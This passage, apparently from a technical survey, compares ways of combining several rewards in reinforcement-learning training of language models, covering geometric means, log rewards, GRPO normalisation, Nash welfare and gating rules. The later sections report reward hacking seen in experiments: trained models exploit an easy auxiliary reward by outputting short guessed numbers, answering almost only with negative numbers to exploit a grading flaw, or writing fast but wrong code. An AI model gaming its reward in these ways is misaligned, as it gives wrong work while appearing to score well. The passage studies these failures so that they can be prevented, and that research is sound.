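| Logarithm of the geometric mean | 90 | 9,000 | no limit |

Two rewards between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so the factor is at most exp(1/β), which is 7.4 here. A failure that is common at the start therefore stays common. If the starting policy writes the (0.9, 0) output nine times out of ten and the good one otherwise, the optimum for the geometric mean still writes the failed output 60% of the time. Of the three rewards, only the logarithm has an optimum that never writes it.

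A developer could instead keep the geometric mean and weaken the KL penalty. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 suppresses the (0.9, 0.01) output by a factor of about 3,100, up from 5. But this also magnifies small differences between good outputs, making (0.9, 0.9) 2.7 times as likely as (0.8, 0.8), up from 1.2 times. The logarithm at β = 0.5 suppresses the (0.9, 0.01) output by a factor of 90 and makes (0.9, 0.9) only 1.3 times as likely as (0.8, 0.8).

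With the logarithm of the weighted geometric mean as the reward, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and the optimum is the starting policy multiplied by powers of the scores:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,w_i/\beta}$$

This works like a filter that keeps each output of the starting policy with a probability equal to the product on the right. With two equal weights and β = 0.5, both exponents are 1, so the filter keeps 81% of outputs scored (0.9, 0.9) and 0.9% of those scored (0.9, 0.01), hence the ratio of 90. If each score is the probability that an output is good on that quality, this is the target from which Wang and colleagues derived their log-sigmoid reward.

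The logarithm of the product of n rewards is n times the logarithm of their geometric mean, so switching from the geometric mean to the product inside the logarithm has the same effect as dividing β by n.

### What the logarithm costs

The logarithmic reward needs a positive floor on the scores. A language model gives every output some positive probability, so without a floor, a single output with a zero score makes the average reward minus infinity for every policy that training can reach. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) evaluates policies by their KL divergence from the optimum, which also becomes infinite in this case.

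The logarithm also exaggerates differences between very low scores. Outputs at (0.9, 0.01) and (0.9, 0.000001) are both useless, but their logarithmic rewards differ by 4.6, about twice the difference between (0.9, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.01). Much of that 4.6 may be noise in the reward model.

GRPO's normalisation spreads this noise to the good outputs. Suppose a group contains three good outputs, with geometric means of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the output with rewards of 0.9 and 0.000001.

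| Reward | Advantages of the three decent outputs | Advantage of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.85, 0.57, 0.28 | −1.70 |
| Logarithm | 0.62, 0.58, 0.53 | −1.73 |
| Logarithm, with scores floored at 0.01 | 0.71, 0.58, 0.44 | −1.72 |

Under the logarithm, the extreme failure almost erases the differences between the decent outputs, and the floor partly restores them. Rare failures also make the updates uneven. If a policy fails on 1% of outputs, about 72% of batches of 32 contain no failure, and in the rest a single failure can dominate the update.

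The logarithm gives a clear signal even when every output is poor. If one score doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 while the other stays at 0.9, the product rises by 0.009, the geometric mean by 0.04 and the logarithm of the geometric mean by 0.35.

### How GRPO changes the comparison

The factors of 2.4, 5 and 90 hold for the standard KL-penalised objective. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO has a different optimum. In a group of two outputs, the better one gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however far apart their rewards are, so the product, the geometric mean and a floored logarithm train the model identically.

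We can apply their formulas to the two outputs above, again with β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities. With groups of two, the good output becomes 4.2 times as likely as the bad one under any of the rewards in the table. With very large groups, it becomes about 18 times as likely. These figures ignore GRPO's clipping of large updates. The sizes of the rewards matter again when a prompt has more than two possible outputs and the groups are larger than two.

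Vojnovic and Yun trace the difference partly to GRPO's penalty term, which in effect measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the ordinary KL penalty. A developer who wants the starting policy multiplied by powers of the scores can switch to the ordinary penalty and stop dividing by the group's standard deviation.

### Geometric mixtures of separately trained policies

Instead of combining rewards before training, a developer can train one policy per reward and combine the policies when they generate text. This allows the weights to change without retraining. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, study the weighted geometric mixture, which multiplies the probabilities that the policies give to a complete response. If each policy πᵢ is the exact optimum for its own reward Rᵢ, with the same starting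 policy and the same β, then

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iR_i(x,y)\Big)$$

Multiplying the policies is therefore equivalent to adding their rewards, so it multiplies the scores only if each policy was trained on the logarithm of its score. In the example with β = 0.5, mixing two policies trained on the plain scores makes the good output 2.4 times as likely as the one at (0.9, 0.01), the same as under the arithmetic mean. Mixing policies trained on the log scores makes it 90 times as likely.

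Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derive a version in which the exponents need not sum to 1, and the starting policy's exponent is 1 minus their sum. If two policies each have an exponent of 0.3, the starting policy has 0.4, and the result is the equally weighted mixture with a KL penalty 1.67 times as strong. Exponents that sum to more than 1 correspond to a weaker penalty. In a summarisation test with a single reward, the approximation was close to a retrained model for small exponents but became less accurate as the exponent grew.

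The approximation is necessary because language models write one token at a time, and multiplying next-token probabilities does not give the same result as multiplying the probabilities of whole responses. Kurennoy and colleagues illustrate this with two policies that write two tokens. Both start with token A 37.5% of the time and token B 62.5% of the time. After A, both choose evenly between two continuations. After B, one policy picks the first continuation 90% of the time and the other picks the second 90% of the time. The true mixture starts with B only half the time, because the policies favor different continuations after B. The token-by-token method does not account for this difference when it chooses the first token, so it starts with B 62.5% of the time.

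Kurennoy and colleagues analyse a method for correcting the error. It samples several responses, records how much the policies disagreed along each, and then goes through the responses in order. A response with less disagreement always replaces the current choice, while one with more disagreement replaces it only sometimes. In the example, one extra response reduces the share that starts with B from 62.5% to 53%. On problems small enough to calculate the error exactly, the first extra response removed about 70–95% of it. However, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with response length. The mixture can also differ from a jointly trained policy when the separate policies are only approximately optimal.

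### Multiplying each output's scores or multiplying averages

The methods so far multiply the scores of each output and then average the products. Some researchers reverse the order, averaging each score over all outputs and then multiplying the averages. For the earlier policy that alternates between outputs scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average product is 0, but the product of the averages is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

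For two scores, the covariance links the two results:

$$\mathbb{E}[s_1s_2]=\mathbb{E}[s_1]\,\mathbb{E}[s_2]+\mathrm{Cov}(s_1,s_2)$$

The covariance is −0.25 for the alternating policy, 0.25 for the earlier gamble and 0 for the policy that always scores (0.5, 0.5). Their average products are 0, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, but the product of the averages is 0.25 for all three. Fan and colleagues note that the average geometric mean cannot exceed the geometric mean of the averages. Reporting only the geometric mean of the averages can therefore make a model look more balanced than its outputs are.

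If rewards are combined before averaging, the result is called the expected scalarised return (ESR). If they are combined after averaging, it is called the scalarised expected return (SER). *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of when each is suitable. A patient goes through a treatment once and cares about that one outcome, so ESR is suitable. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average speed and power use, so SER is suitable. The two are equal for a weighted sum, but *AETDICE* (2026) points out that they are not generally equal for a non-linear rule. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) shows that two users with the same non-linear preferences can want different policies if one needs ESR and the other needs SER. ESR also suits a chatbot user who reads a single answer, because that user, like the patient,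 cares about one outcome.

Mertens and colleagues describe a third option, combining the rewards at every step. If one turn of a conversation has rewards (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), multiplying the rewards within each turn and then adding the results gives 0, while adding up each reward across turns and then multiplying the totals gives 1. They argue that some problems need several timescales at once. For example, a worker handling toxic substances can be harmed by a high dose in one day or by moderate doses over a month.

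To train on the product of averages, one can take its logarithm and differentiate. With Vᵢ for the current average of score i, this gives

$$\nabla\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\log V_i=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_i}{V_i}\,\nabla V_i$$

Each update is the same as for a weighted sum with weights wᵢ/Vᵢ. With equal wᵢ, if helpfulness averages 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2, an increase in harmlessness counts four times as much as an equal increase in helpfulness. The weights adjust as the averages change, but a zero on one score does not cancel an output's credit for the other. Once both averages reach 0.5, outputs scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all receive the same reward.

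Combining before averaging can make the optimisation harder. Fan and colleagues prove that when rewards build up over many steps, even finding a policy arbitrarily close to the best average geometric mean is computationally intractable. The problem includes fairly allocating indivisible goods one at a time, where the right choice depends on what each person already has. By contrast, the geometric mean of averages can be optimised efficiently. A sequence generator scored once, at the end, needs no special algorithm to combine scores before averaging, because the combined score is an ordinary single reward and the model's state already includes everything it has written.

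### Nash welfare

When the scores are benefits to different people, economists call their product, or its root, Nash welfare, after Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to the average total reward each person gets from a policy. They adapt four axioms from economics:

- **Pareto optimality:** a policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody must rank higher.
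- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives, with neutrality:** the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each person's values under them.
- **Anonymity:** exchanging the people's positions does not change the result.
- **Continuity:** if a policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is equally good.

Mandal and Gan prove that any measure satisfying all four conditions must rank policies by the product of the values. The minimum violates the first two conditions. The generalised Gini measure, a sum with larger weights for worse-off people, violates the second.

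The second axiom includes scale invariance, the independence from units described earlier. If a policy change halves one person's value and triples another's, the product rises by a factor of 1.5 whatever the starting values, while the sum may rise or fall depending on them.

These axioms are less convincing when applied to the qualities of a single output. Anonymity requires equal weights, which is reasonable for people but not necessarily for qualities such as accuracy and politeness.

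*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* uses the geometric mean of average values to train one policy for several groups with conflicting preferences. In its example, one group gives answers A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and an equally large group gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. A single reward model trained on everyone's choices scores the three answers equally. Learning each group's rewards separately and multiplying them identifies B as the compromise. The method's main guarantees cover policies that always give the same answer to a prompt. A policy that chose A or C with equal probability would also give each group an average reward of 0.5, the same as B.

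The paper also adds a constant to every reward to keep the values positive, and acknowledges that its size can change the best policy.

*Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) studies a system that learns from several users' pairwise choices, such as one that picks the music for a shared workplace each day. An option's score for a user is twice the probability that the user would choose it over their favourite. The system maximises the product of the users' average scores. Taking the root after averaging doesn't change which policy is best, unlike taking it inside the average, but it can affect how fast a system learns. Ahmed and Ghasemi cite earlier work on a related problem in which the total loss over T rounds grows as √T for the product, but as T^((D−1)/D) for the geometric mean over D users, or T^0.8 for five users.

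Learning is slow in their own setting because the system must try each user's favourite to measure the other options against it, and that favourite may score zero for everyone else, which makes the product zero. They prove that the total loss must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), whereas standard methods for a single set of preferences can keep it to log T.

Averaging first makes sense for the workplace, because playing different groups' music on different days can be fair. It makes less sense for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a later harmless refusal does not undo a harmful answer.

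*GTAlign* (2025) uses the square root of the product of user welfare and LLM welfare when training an assistant. It requires the combined value to be zero if either is zero, and to rise whenever one improves and the other does not fall. These requirements conflict when one is zero, because the combined value stays at zero even if the other improves.

The table shows the order of averaging in each of these works, along with the molecule experiments of Gao and colleagues.

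| Work | What it multiplies | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Probabilities of being good on each quality | Within each output, as a sum of logarithms |
| Gao and colleagues | Property scores of a molecule | Within each output |
| *GTAlign* | User welfare and LLM welfare | Within each output |
| Fan and colleagues | Total rewards of different users | Within each run, then averaged |
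| Mandal and Gan | Average total rewards of different people | After averaging |
| *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* | Average rewards of different groups | After averaging |
| Ahmed and Ghasemi | Average scores of different users | After averaging |

The order of averaging does not matter when choosing a single outcome. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) looks for the deal with the largest product of payoffs and requires every payoff to be at least slightly above zero so that its logarithm is finite. This requirement excludes any deal that leaves a player with nothing, whereas a floor on a training score keeps the failed output and limits its penalty.

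Methods named after Nash do not all multiply rewards. Nash learning from human feedback, which Vojnovic and Yun describe, looks for the equilibrium of a game between two policies. *RVPO* (2026) identifies the average of separately normalised rewards with a "geometric/Nash" point, because that average is the logarithm of the geometric mean of their exponentials. A low reward still has no veto, since 2 and −2 give the same average as 0 and 0. *RVPO* replaces the average with a soft minimum, which penalises the uneven pair. *GEOMA*, by Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues, first corrects for correlations between rewards and then combines them with rules such as Nash welfare or a soft minimum. It reports average accuracy on maths problems 1.5% higher than with the plain average of normalised rewards, but the gain reflects both steps, so it does not show what Nash welfare contributes.

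## Training when one reward is easier to earn than another

Rewards are seldom equally hard to earn. A small language model may solve a difficult maths problem once in fifteen attempts, but it can write a short answer every time. Training reinforces whatever earned reward in the model's own samples, so the easier reward can change the model before the harder one has been earned often enough to have much effect. Multiplying the rewards prevents one version of this problem but causes another.

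### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a model in GRPO training writes four answers to a maths problem. The last two columns show each answer's combined reward minus the group's mean, which is 1.0 for the sum and 0.25 for the product.

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Sum minus mean | Product minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Correct, short | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
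| Wrong, long | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.25 |

With the sum, training lowers the probability of the long wrong answer four times as strongly as that of the short wrong one, so a model that cannot yet solve the problem learns to give short wrong answers. The product gives both wrong answers a reward of zero because their correctness score is zero.

However, the product gives the correct long answer a reward of 0.2, which is below the group's mean of 0.25, so training makes this answer less likely even though it is correct. The effect is small here because the long answer's advantage is −0.15, compared with 1.68 for the correct short answer. It grows as more of the group's answers are correct and short.

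Adding the rewards and multiplying them differ most on a prompt where all four answers are wrong. The sums differ only because some answers are shorter, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into advantages of 1 and −1. The products are all zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt.

### GR3

Reinforcement learning often makes language models wordier, because reward models tend to prefer long answers and longer reasoning can slightly raise the chance of a correct answer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) counters this with GR3 (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), which multiplies each answer's reward by a factor that falls with its length.

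They first work out how a brevity score S affects the advantage when one adds it to the main reward R with weight λ, and when one multiplies R by it. With μ for a group mean, the two rewards minus their means are

$$\text{adding:}\quad (R-\mu_R)+\lambda\,(S-\mu_S)$$

$$\text{multiplying:}\quad R\,(S-\mu_S)+\mu_S\,(R-\mu_R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,S)$$

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation. In the first formula, brevity has the same weight λ whether the answer is good or bad. In the second, its weight is R, so brevity makes no difference between two wrong answers and counts fully between two perfect ones. In the four-answer example, both means are 0.5 and the covariance is 0. The correct long answer gets 1 × (−0.3) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05, and each wrong answer gets 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25, as in the table.

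GR3 limits the side effect on correct long answers by using a mild factor. For an answer of length ℓ in a group with average length ℓ̄, it is

$$S=\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

With α = 0.33, the setting for maths and code, the factor is 0.86 at half the average length, 0.75 at the average and 0.60 at twice the average. If the short answers in the example have 500 tokens and the long ones 1,500, a correct short answer earns 0.86 and a correct long one earns 0.67. Both are now above the group's mean of 0.38.

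No value of α guarantees that every correct answer scores above its group's mean reward. With α = 0.33 and half of the group correct, a correct answer falls below the mean only if it is at least about five times the average length. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, being about a quarter longer than average is enough. If all are correct but differ in length, the longest falls below the mean however small α is.

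Li, Lou and colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement, that a top-scoring answer of average length should not get a negative advantage. With R_max for the highest reward in the group, this means

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha}\;\ge\;\text{mean rescaled reward of the group}$$

GR3 tests several values of α in a short calibration phase at the start of training and picks the largest one that meets the condition in nearly all cases, such as 99.9%. The condition fails when every answer earns the maximum, because the factor's curve is convex. With equal numbers of 500-token and 1,500-token answers, the mean factor is 0.764, slightly above the 0.752 for a 1,000-token answer. GR3 drops such groups from training.

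The table gives scores with average token counts in brackets. The maths and code results come from a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the chat results from Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Starting model | GRPO without length control | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 39.4 (14,032) | 44.7 (12,540) | 46.9 (8,582) |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
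| MultiPL-E (code) | 69.7 (4,121) | 71.1 (4,794) | 70.9 (2,127) |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |

GR3 shortened the answers on every test. Scores rose in maths and chat and fell by less than one point in code. When Li, Lou and colleagues added a length penalty instead, answers shrank quickly and the task reward suffered at every penalty weight they tried. The product also needs tuning, since with α = 1 a smaller model's answers became much shorter but its accuracy improved little over the starting model.

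The chat experiments used Fu and colleagues' sigmoid score with a reference output, and calibration gave an α of only 0.00133. At this α, doubling an answer's length lowers its reward by about 0.1%. Answers were still half as long as under plain GRPO, because the normalisation magnifies small differences between answers with nearly equal rewards.

### Groups without signal

The model learns nothing from a group of outputs with identical rewards, and multiplying several 0/1 checks makes such groups common. If four independent checks each pass on 30% of outputs, all four pass on 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of outputs. In a group of eight, there is then a 94% chance that all eight rewards are zero. Adding the checks instead gives eight equal totals in fewer than one group in a thousand.

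| Pass rate of each of four checks | Outputs with a nonzero product | Groups of eight without signal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% | 94% |
| 50% | 6% | 60% |
| 70% | 24% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 3% |

At a pass rate of 30%, a group would need about 85 outputs for an even chance of at least one nonzero product. The problem is smaller if the checks tend to pass on the same outputs. It is also temporary if training starts at all, because each rise in a pass rate makes the next update more likely.

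A single hard check can have the same effect. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition maths with a 0/1 reward and eight attempts per problem. On about 70% of the steps, every reward was zero and the update was exactly zero. Verma nearly stopped the run because the model didn't appear to be learning, but it was learning from the remaining steps, which had a mean reward of 0.48.

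Graded scores seldom multiply to exactly zero, but their products may still not give a useful signal. If eight products all lie between 0.0001 and 0.0003, GRPO rescales them into advantages of normal size, and the model may train on noise.

### Partial credit, warm-up and curricula

The most direct remedy is to reward progress short of complete success. SCOPE-RL, a training method from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, does so by splitting hard maths problems into sub-questions. A teacher model writes the sub-questions in advance, and the generator never sees their answers. If m is the number of sub-questions and k is how many the generator answers correctly before its first mistake, the reward is

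$$R=\beta\,\frac{k}{m}+(1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[\,k=m\text{ and the final answer is correct}\,]$$

The last factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.5 and four sub-questions, an output that gets the first two right and the third wrong earns 0.25, whatever it writes for the fourth. A correct final answer adds to the reward only if all the sub-answers are right.

This rule adds up running products, since each sub-question counts only if all the earlier ones are correct. The same method works for separate checks. If the reward is the number of checks passed before the first failure, the share of groups without signal in the earlier example falls from 94% to 6%. If correctness is checked first, a wrong answer also earns nothing for brevity.

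Liu, Xu and colleagues used sub-questions only when fewer than half of eight attempts at the original problem succeeded. Training Qwen3-8B this way raised its average accuracy on four science and maths tests to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for ordinary GRPO. The same sampling scheme without sub-questions gave 56.9%. Using sub-questions on every problem gave only 58.5%, so the partial credit they provided helped most where complete success was rare.

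A second remedy is supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Verma recommends fine-tuning on a few hundred worked solutions if the model's outputs are malformed or don't follow the answer format. Raising each pass rate from 30% to 70% would cut the share of groups without signal from 94% to 11%. A developer can also start with easier prompts that the model solves on some attempts but not all.

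Some training programs use dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose outputs all receive the same reward and samples new prompts until the batch is full. At the 30% pass rate, the program would have to generate about 16 groups, or 127 outputs, for each group that the model can learn from. Dynamic sampling is therefore practical when a minority of groups are discarded, but it requires a lot of extra generation when nearly all are.

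Rewards can also follow a curriculum. SCOPE-RL first trains for correctness, then scores the quality of the reasoning in correct answers. When Liu, Xu and colleagues mixed the two stages from the start, average accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 66.4% when they ran the stages in sequence. They explain that a quality reward restricted to correct answers provides little signal until the model produces enough of them.

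### Factors that stay above zero

In its second stage, SCOPE-RL multiplies several scores but keeps most of them well away from zero. A language model labels each step of a correct solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, an unnecessary reversal or an error. The reward is the share of useful steps, times a penalty factor for each of the other types, times a factor that falls slowly with the number of steps N:

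$$Q=S_u\cdot\prod_{k}(1-\lambda_k r_k)\cdot\frac{1}{1+0.5\ln(N+1)}$$

S_u is the useful share, r_k is the share of steps of type k, and λ_k is 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones, 0.25 for reversals and 0.40 for errors. Suppose a correct solution has ten steps, of which six are useful, two mechanical, one redundant and one an error. The penalty factors are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96, the length factor is 0.45, and the reward is 0.6 × 0.93 × 0.45 = 0.25. Together, the penalties can remove at most 40% of the reward, so one bad step cannot reduce a correct solution's reward to 0. A wrong final answer earns 0.

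The second stage raised average accuracy slightly, from 65.9% to 66.4%, but shortened answers from 6,948 to 5,815 tokens. Removing the penalty factors lowered accuracy to 60.9%. Removing the length factor lowered it to 63.3% and lengthened answers to 7,882 tokens. These tests support the individual factors, but none compared bounded factors with an ordinary product.

A developer can turn any score s into a bounded factor, 1 − λ(1 − s), which ranges from 1 − λ to 1. The earlier floor formula, 0.01 + 0.99s, is the case λ = 0.99. If all four checks in the example become factors with λ = 0.5, each failure halves the reward, and groups without signal become as rare as they are with the sum.

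However, bounding every factor would allow compensation again. A wrong answer that passes the other three checks would earn 0.5, while a correct answer that fails the other three would earn 0.125. Only the factor for the most important quality should therefore be able to reach zero.

### Why an easy reward takes over a sum

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a model can satisfy an auxiliary reward such as brevity more reliably than a primary reward such as correctness. Each reward is 0 or 1, and the model chooses between three behaviours. One earns nothing. The easy behaviour always earns the auxiliary reward and, with probability η, the primary reward too. The hard behaviour earns both with probability η; otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ.

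A combining rule f is symmetric if exchanging the two rewards leaves the result unchanged, as in an equally weighted sum. Under such a rule, the expected rewards of the two behaviours differ by

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{easy}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{hard}]=(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big)$$

Suppose η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9 and f is the average of the two rewards. The easy behaviour earns 0.55 and the hard one 0.505, although the hard behaviour is correct 91% of the time and the easy one only 10%. The easy behaviour earns more because the average gives a brief wrong answer the same score as a long correct one, and the model can always produce the brief one.

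The theorem applies to symmetric rules whose output never falls when a reward rises and is higher for one success than for none. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average updates drive the probability of the easy behaviour to 1 in the long run from any starting point. This can take many steps. In the example just given, the easy behaviour took about 10,000 updates to reach a probability of 99% when training started with a strong preference for the hard behaviour.

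The product is symmetric, but the theorem does not apply to it because one success earns the same reward as none. In this model, each behaviour earns a product of 1 with probability η, so the product favours neither.

Taking the logarithm of a product can make the theorem apply again. With a floor of 0.01, a passed check adds 0 and a failed one adds log 0.01, or −4.6. The total then depends only on the number of passed checks, as in a sum. GRPO removes the difference in scale, so the advantages are identical. The same is true of the log-sigmoid sum of Wang and colleagues when both inputs are 0 or 1 and both use the same settings. Li, Woo and colleagues tested it, and it collapsed in the same way as the plain sum. The logarithm of a product therefore differs from a sum only when the scores are graded.

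### Why a small weight may not help

Giving brevity a small weight to protect correctness limits brevity's influence only in groups that contain a correct answer, and such groups are rare on hard prompts. Suppose brevity has a weight of 0.1, and all eight answers to a prompt are wrong but two are short. The short answers earn 0.1 and the others 0, which GRPO normalises to advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. A weight of 0.001 would produce the same advantages.

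Li, Woo and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be relative to the primary weight before training favours the easy behaviour. The values in the table hold for groups of eight answers, none of which satisfies both rewards.

| Success rate of the hard behaviour (ρ) | GRPO, hard behaviour dominant at first | GRPO, easy behaviour dominant at first | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
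|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | no safe value found | 0.3 |

A search of ratios down to 0.001 found no safe value at success rates of 0.2 or less, even when the hard behaviour dominated at first. Training sets usually contain some prompts this hard. Without the division by the standard deviation, the limit equals ρ, so a small weight has its intended effect again. However, the limit still approaches zero on the hardest prompts.

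### A gate on the primary reward

A gate pays the auxiliary rewards only on outputs that earn the primary one. Li, Woo and colleagues call their version Trust-Anchored Gating. With R_P for the primary reward, R_k for the auxiliary rewards and λ_k for their weights, it is

$$R=R_P\cdot\frac{1+\sum_k\lambda_k R_k}{1+\sum_k\lambda_k}$$

With one auxiliary reward and λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. The fraction ranges from 1/(1 + λ) to 1, so the gate is a product in which only the primary score can be zero. In the four-answer example with graded brevity, the correct answers earn 0.6 and 0.9, both above the mean of 0.375. A second theorem shows that with this gate, GRPO's average updates in the three-behaviour model lead to the hard behaviour from any starting point and for any positive λ, if η < 1 and ρ > 0.

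The main experiment used two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on hard maths problems with a limit of 512 tokens. The first auxiliary reward was 1 for answers under 200 tokens. The table gives, in order, pass@4 (the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts), the average length in tokens, and the share of answers that were both correct and short.

| Training reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | Length | Correct and short | 4B: pass@4 | Length | Correct and short |
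|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.006 | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.043 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 9 | 0.119 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 40 | 0.154 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| AND rule | 0.142 | 9 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 9 | 0.127 | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 |
| PG-OT | 0.151 | 9 | 0.137 | 0.203 | 9 | 0.194 |
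| Sum, Dr. GRPO | 0.174 | 29 | 0.144 | 0.212 | 9 | 0.196 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 9 | 0.137 | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 220 | 0.164 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

The AND rule takes the lower of the two rewards. The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight on brevity until half of the answers are short. PG-OT scores an answer by its distance from the best trade-offs in its group. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, and MO-GRPO normalises each reward separately before adding them. Nearly all of the models trained with these methods ended up filling an answer template with a guessed number. The gate kept pass@4 within 3 to 5 percentage points of the level reached by training on correctness alone, and shortened answers by 33% and 44%.

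The second auxiliary reward was 1 if the final answer was negative, though the correct answer is negative on only about 5% of the problems. This reward represents a grading flaw that a model could exploit.

| Training reward | 1.7B: pass@4 | Negative answers | 4B: pass@4 | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 3.6% | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Sum | 0.026 | 99.9% | 0.041 | 100% |
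| Sum weighted 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.040 | 99.9% | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| AND rule | 0.387 | 3.9% | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Lagrangian | 0.035 | 99.9% | 0.040 | 91.9% |
| PG-OT | 0.032 | 99.9% | 0.040 | 100% |
| Sum, Dr. GRPO | 0.036 | 100% | 0.039 | 100% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.033 | 99.9% | 0.021 | 100% |
| Gate | 0.494 | 3.3% | 0.632 | 4.1% |

The weight of 0.1 was safe here for the larger model but not for the smaller one, and with the brevity reward it was safe for neither. Every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led the smaller model to give almost only negative answers. These runs had no KL penalty. In separate runs of the plain sum, a penalty of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, and a penalty of 1 prevented almost all learning.

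The gate also worked in programming, where the auxiliary reward favored short running times. The smaller model trained on the sum learned to write fast programs that gave wrong results, and its pass@4 fell to 0.096, compared with 0.325 after training on correctness alone and 0.355 with the gate. Programs from the model trained with the gate also ran faster than those from the model trained on correctness alone, averaging 307 milliseconds against 359.

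### Why the AND rule collapsed

The AND rule takes the lower of two scores, which for 0/1 rewards equals their product, so it also tests multiplication. When used to combine correctness with brevity, it did no better than adding the two rewards. It never rewarded a wrong answer, but pass@4 fell to 0.142 and 0.219, compared with 0.481 and 0.634 when training on correctness alone.

A possible explanation is that too few answers earned a reward. Before training, only 0.6% of the smaller model's answers and 0.3% of the larger model's were both correct and under 200 tokens. At those rates, 95% of the smaller model's groups of eight answers and 98% of the larger model's contain no rewarded answer. A correct answer of 300 tokens earns 0, the same as a wrong one, so training did not reinforce the longer reasoning that produced most of the correct answers.

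Bare guesses earned the reward about 20 and 70 times as often as the starting models' usual answers. A nine-token answer always meets the length limit, and the collapsed models guessed correctly 12.5% and 20.5% of the time. Four attempts were hardly better than one (14.2% against 12.5% for the smaller model), so the model was mostly repeating the same guess.

Guessing was not the best policy under the AND rule either. The models trained with the gate gave correct short answers 16.4% and 33.2% of the time, and would have earned more AND reward than the models trained on that reward. The product gives the better policy a higher reward, but training got stuck at the worse one because a model that always writes nine tokens no longer produces reasoned answers for GRPO to compare with its guesses.

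The results with negative answers fit this account. Under the AND rule, a model can earn reward only on the 5% of problems whose correct answer is negative. The smaller model still learned some mathematics from them and reached 0.387. The larger model learned to give negative answers, which is the easier way to earn the reward on those problems.

Results from Llama models give further support. These models initially solved about half of an easier set of problems, whereas the Qwen3 models solved 5 to 7% of theirs on a single attempt. When Li, Woo and colleagues rewarded answers under 128 tokens, the Llama models trained with the AND rule learned to reason within the limit instead of just guessing, and their single-attempt accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.62. Accuracy was 0.66 and 0.63 with the gate and 0.77 when only correctness was rewarded, so rewarding brevity lowered accuracy under every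 rule.

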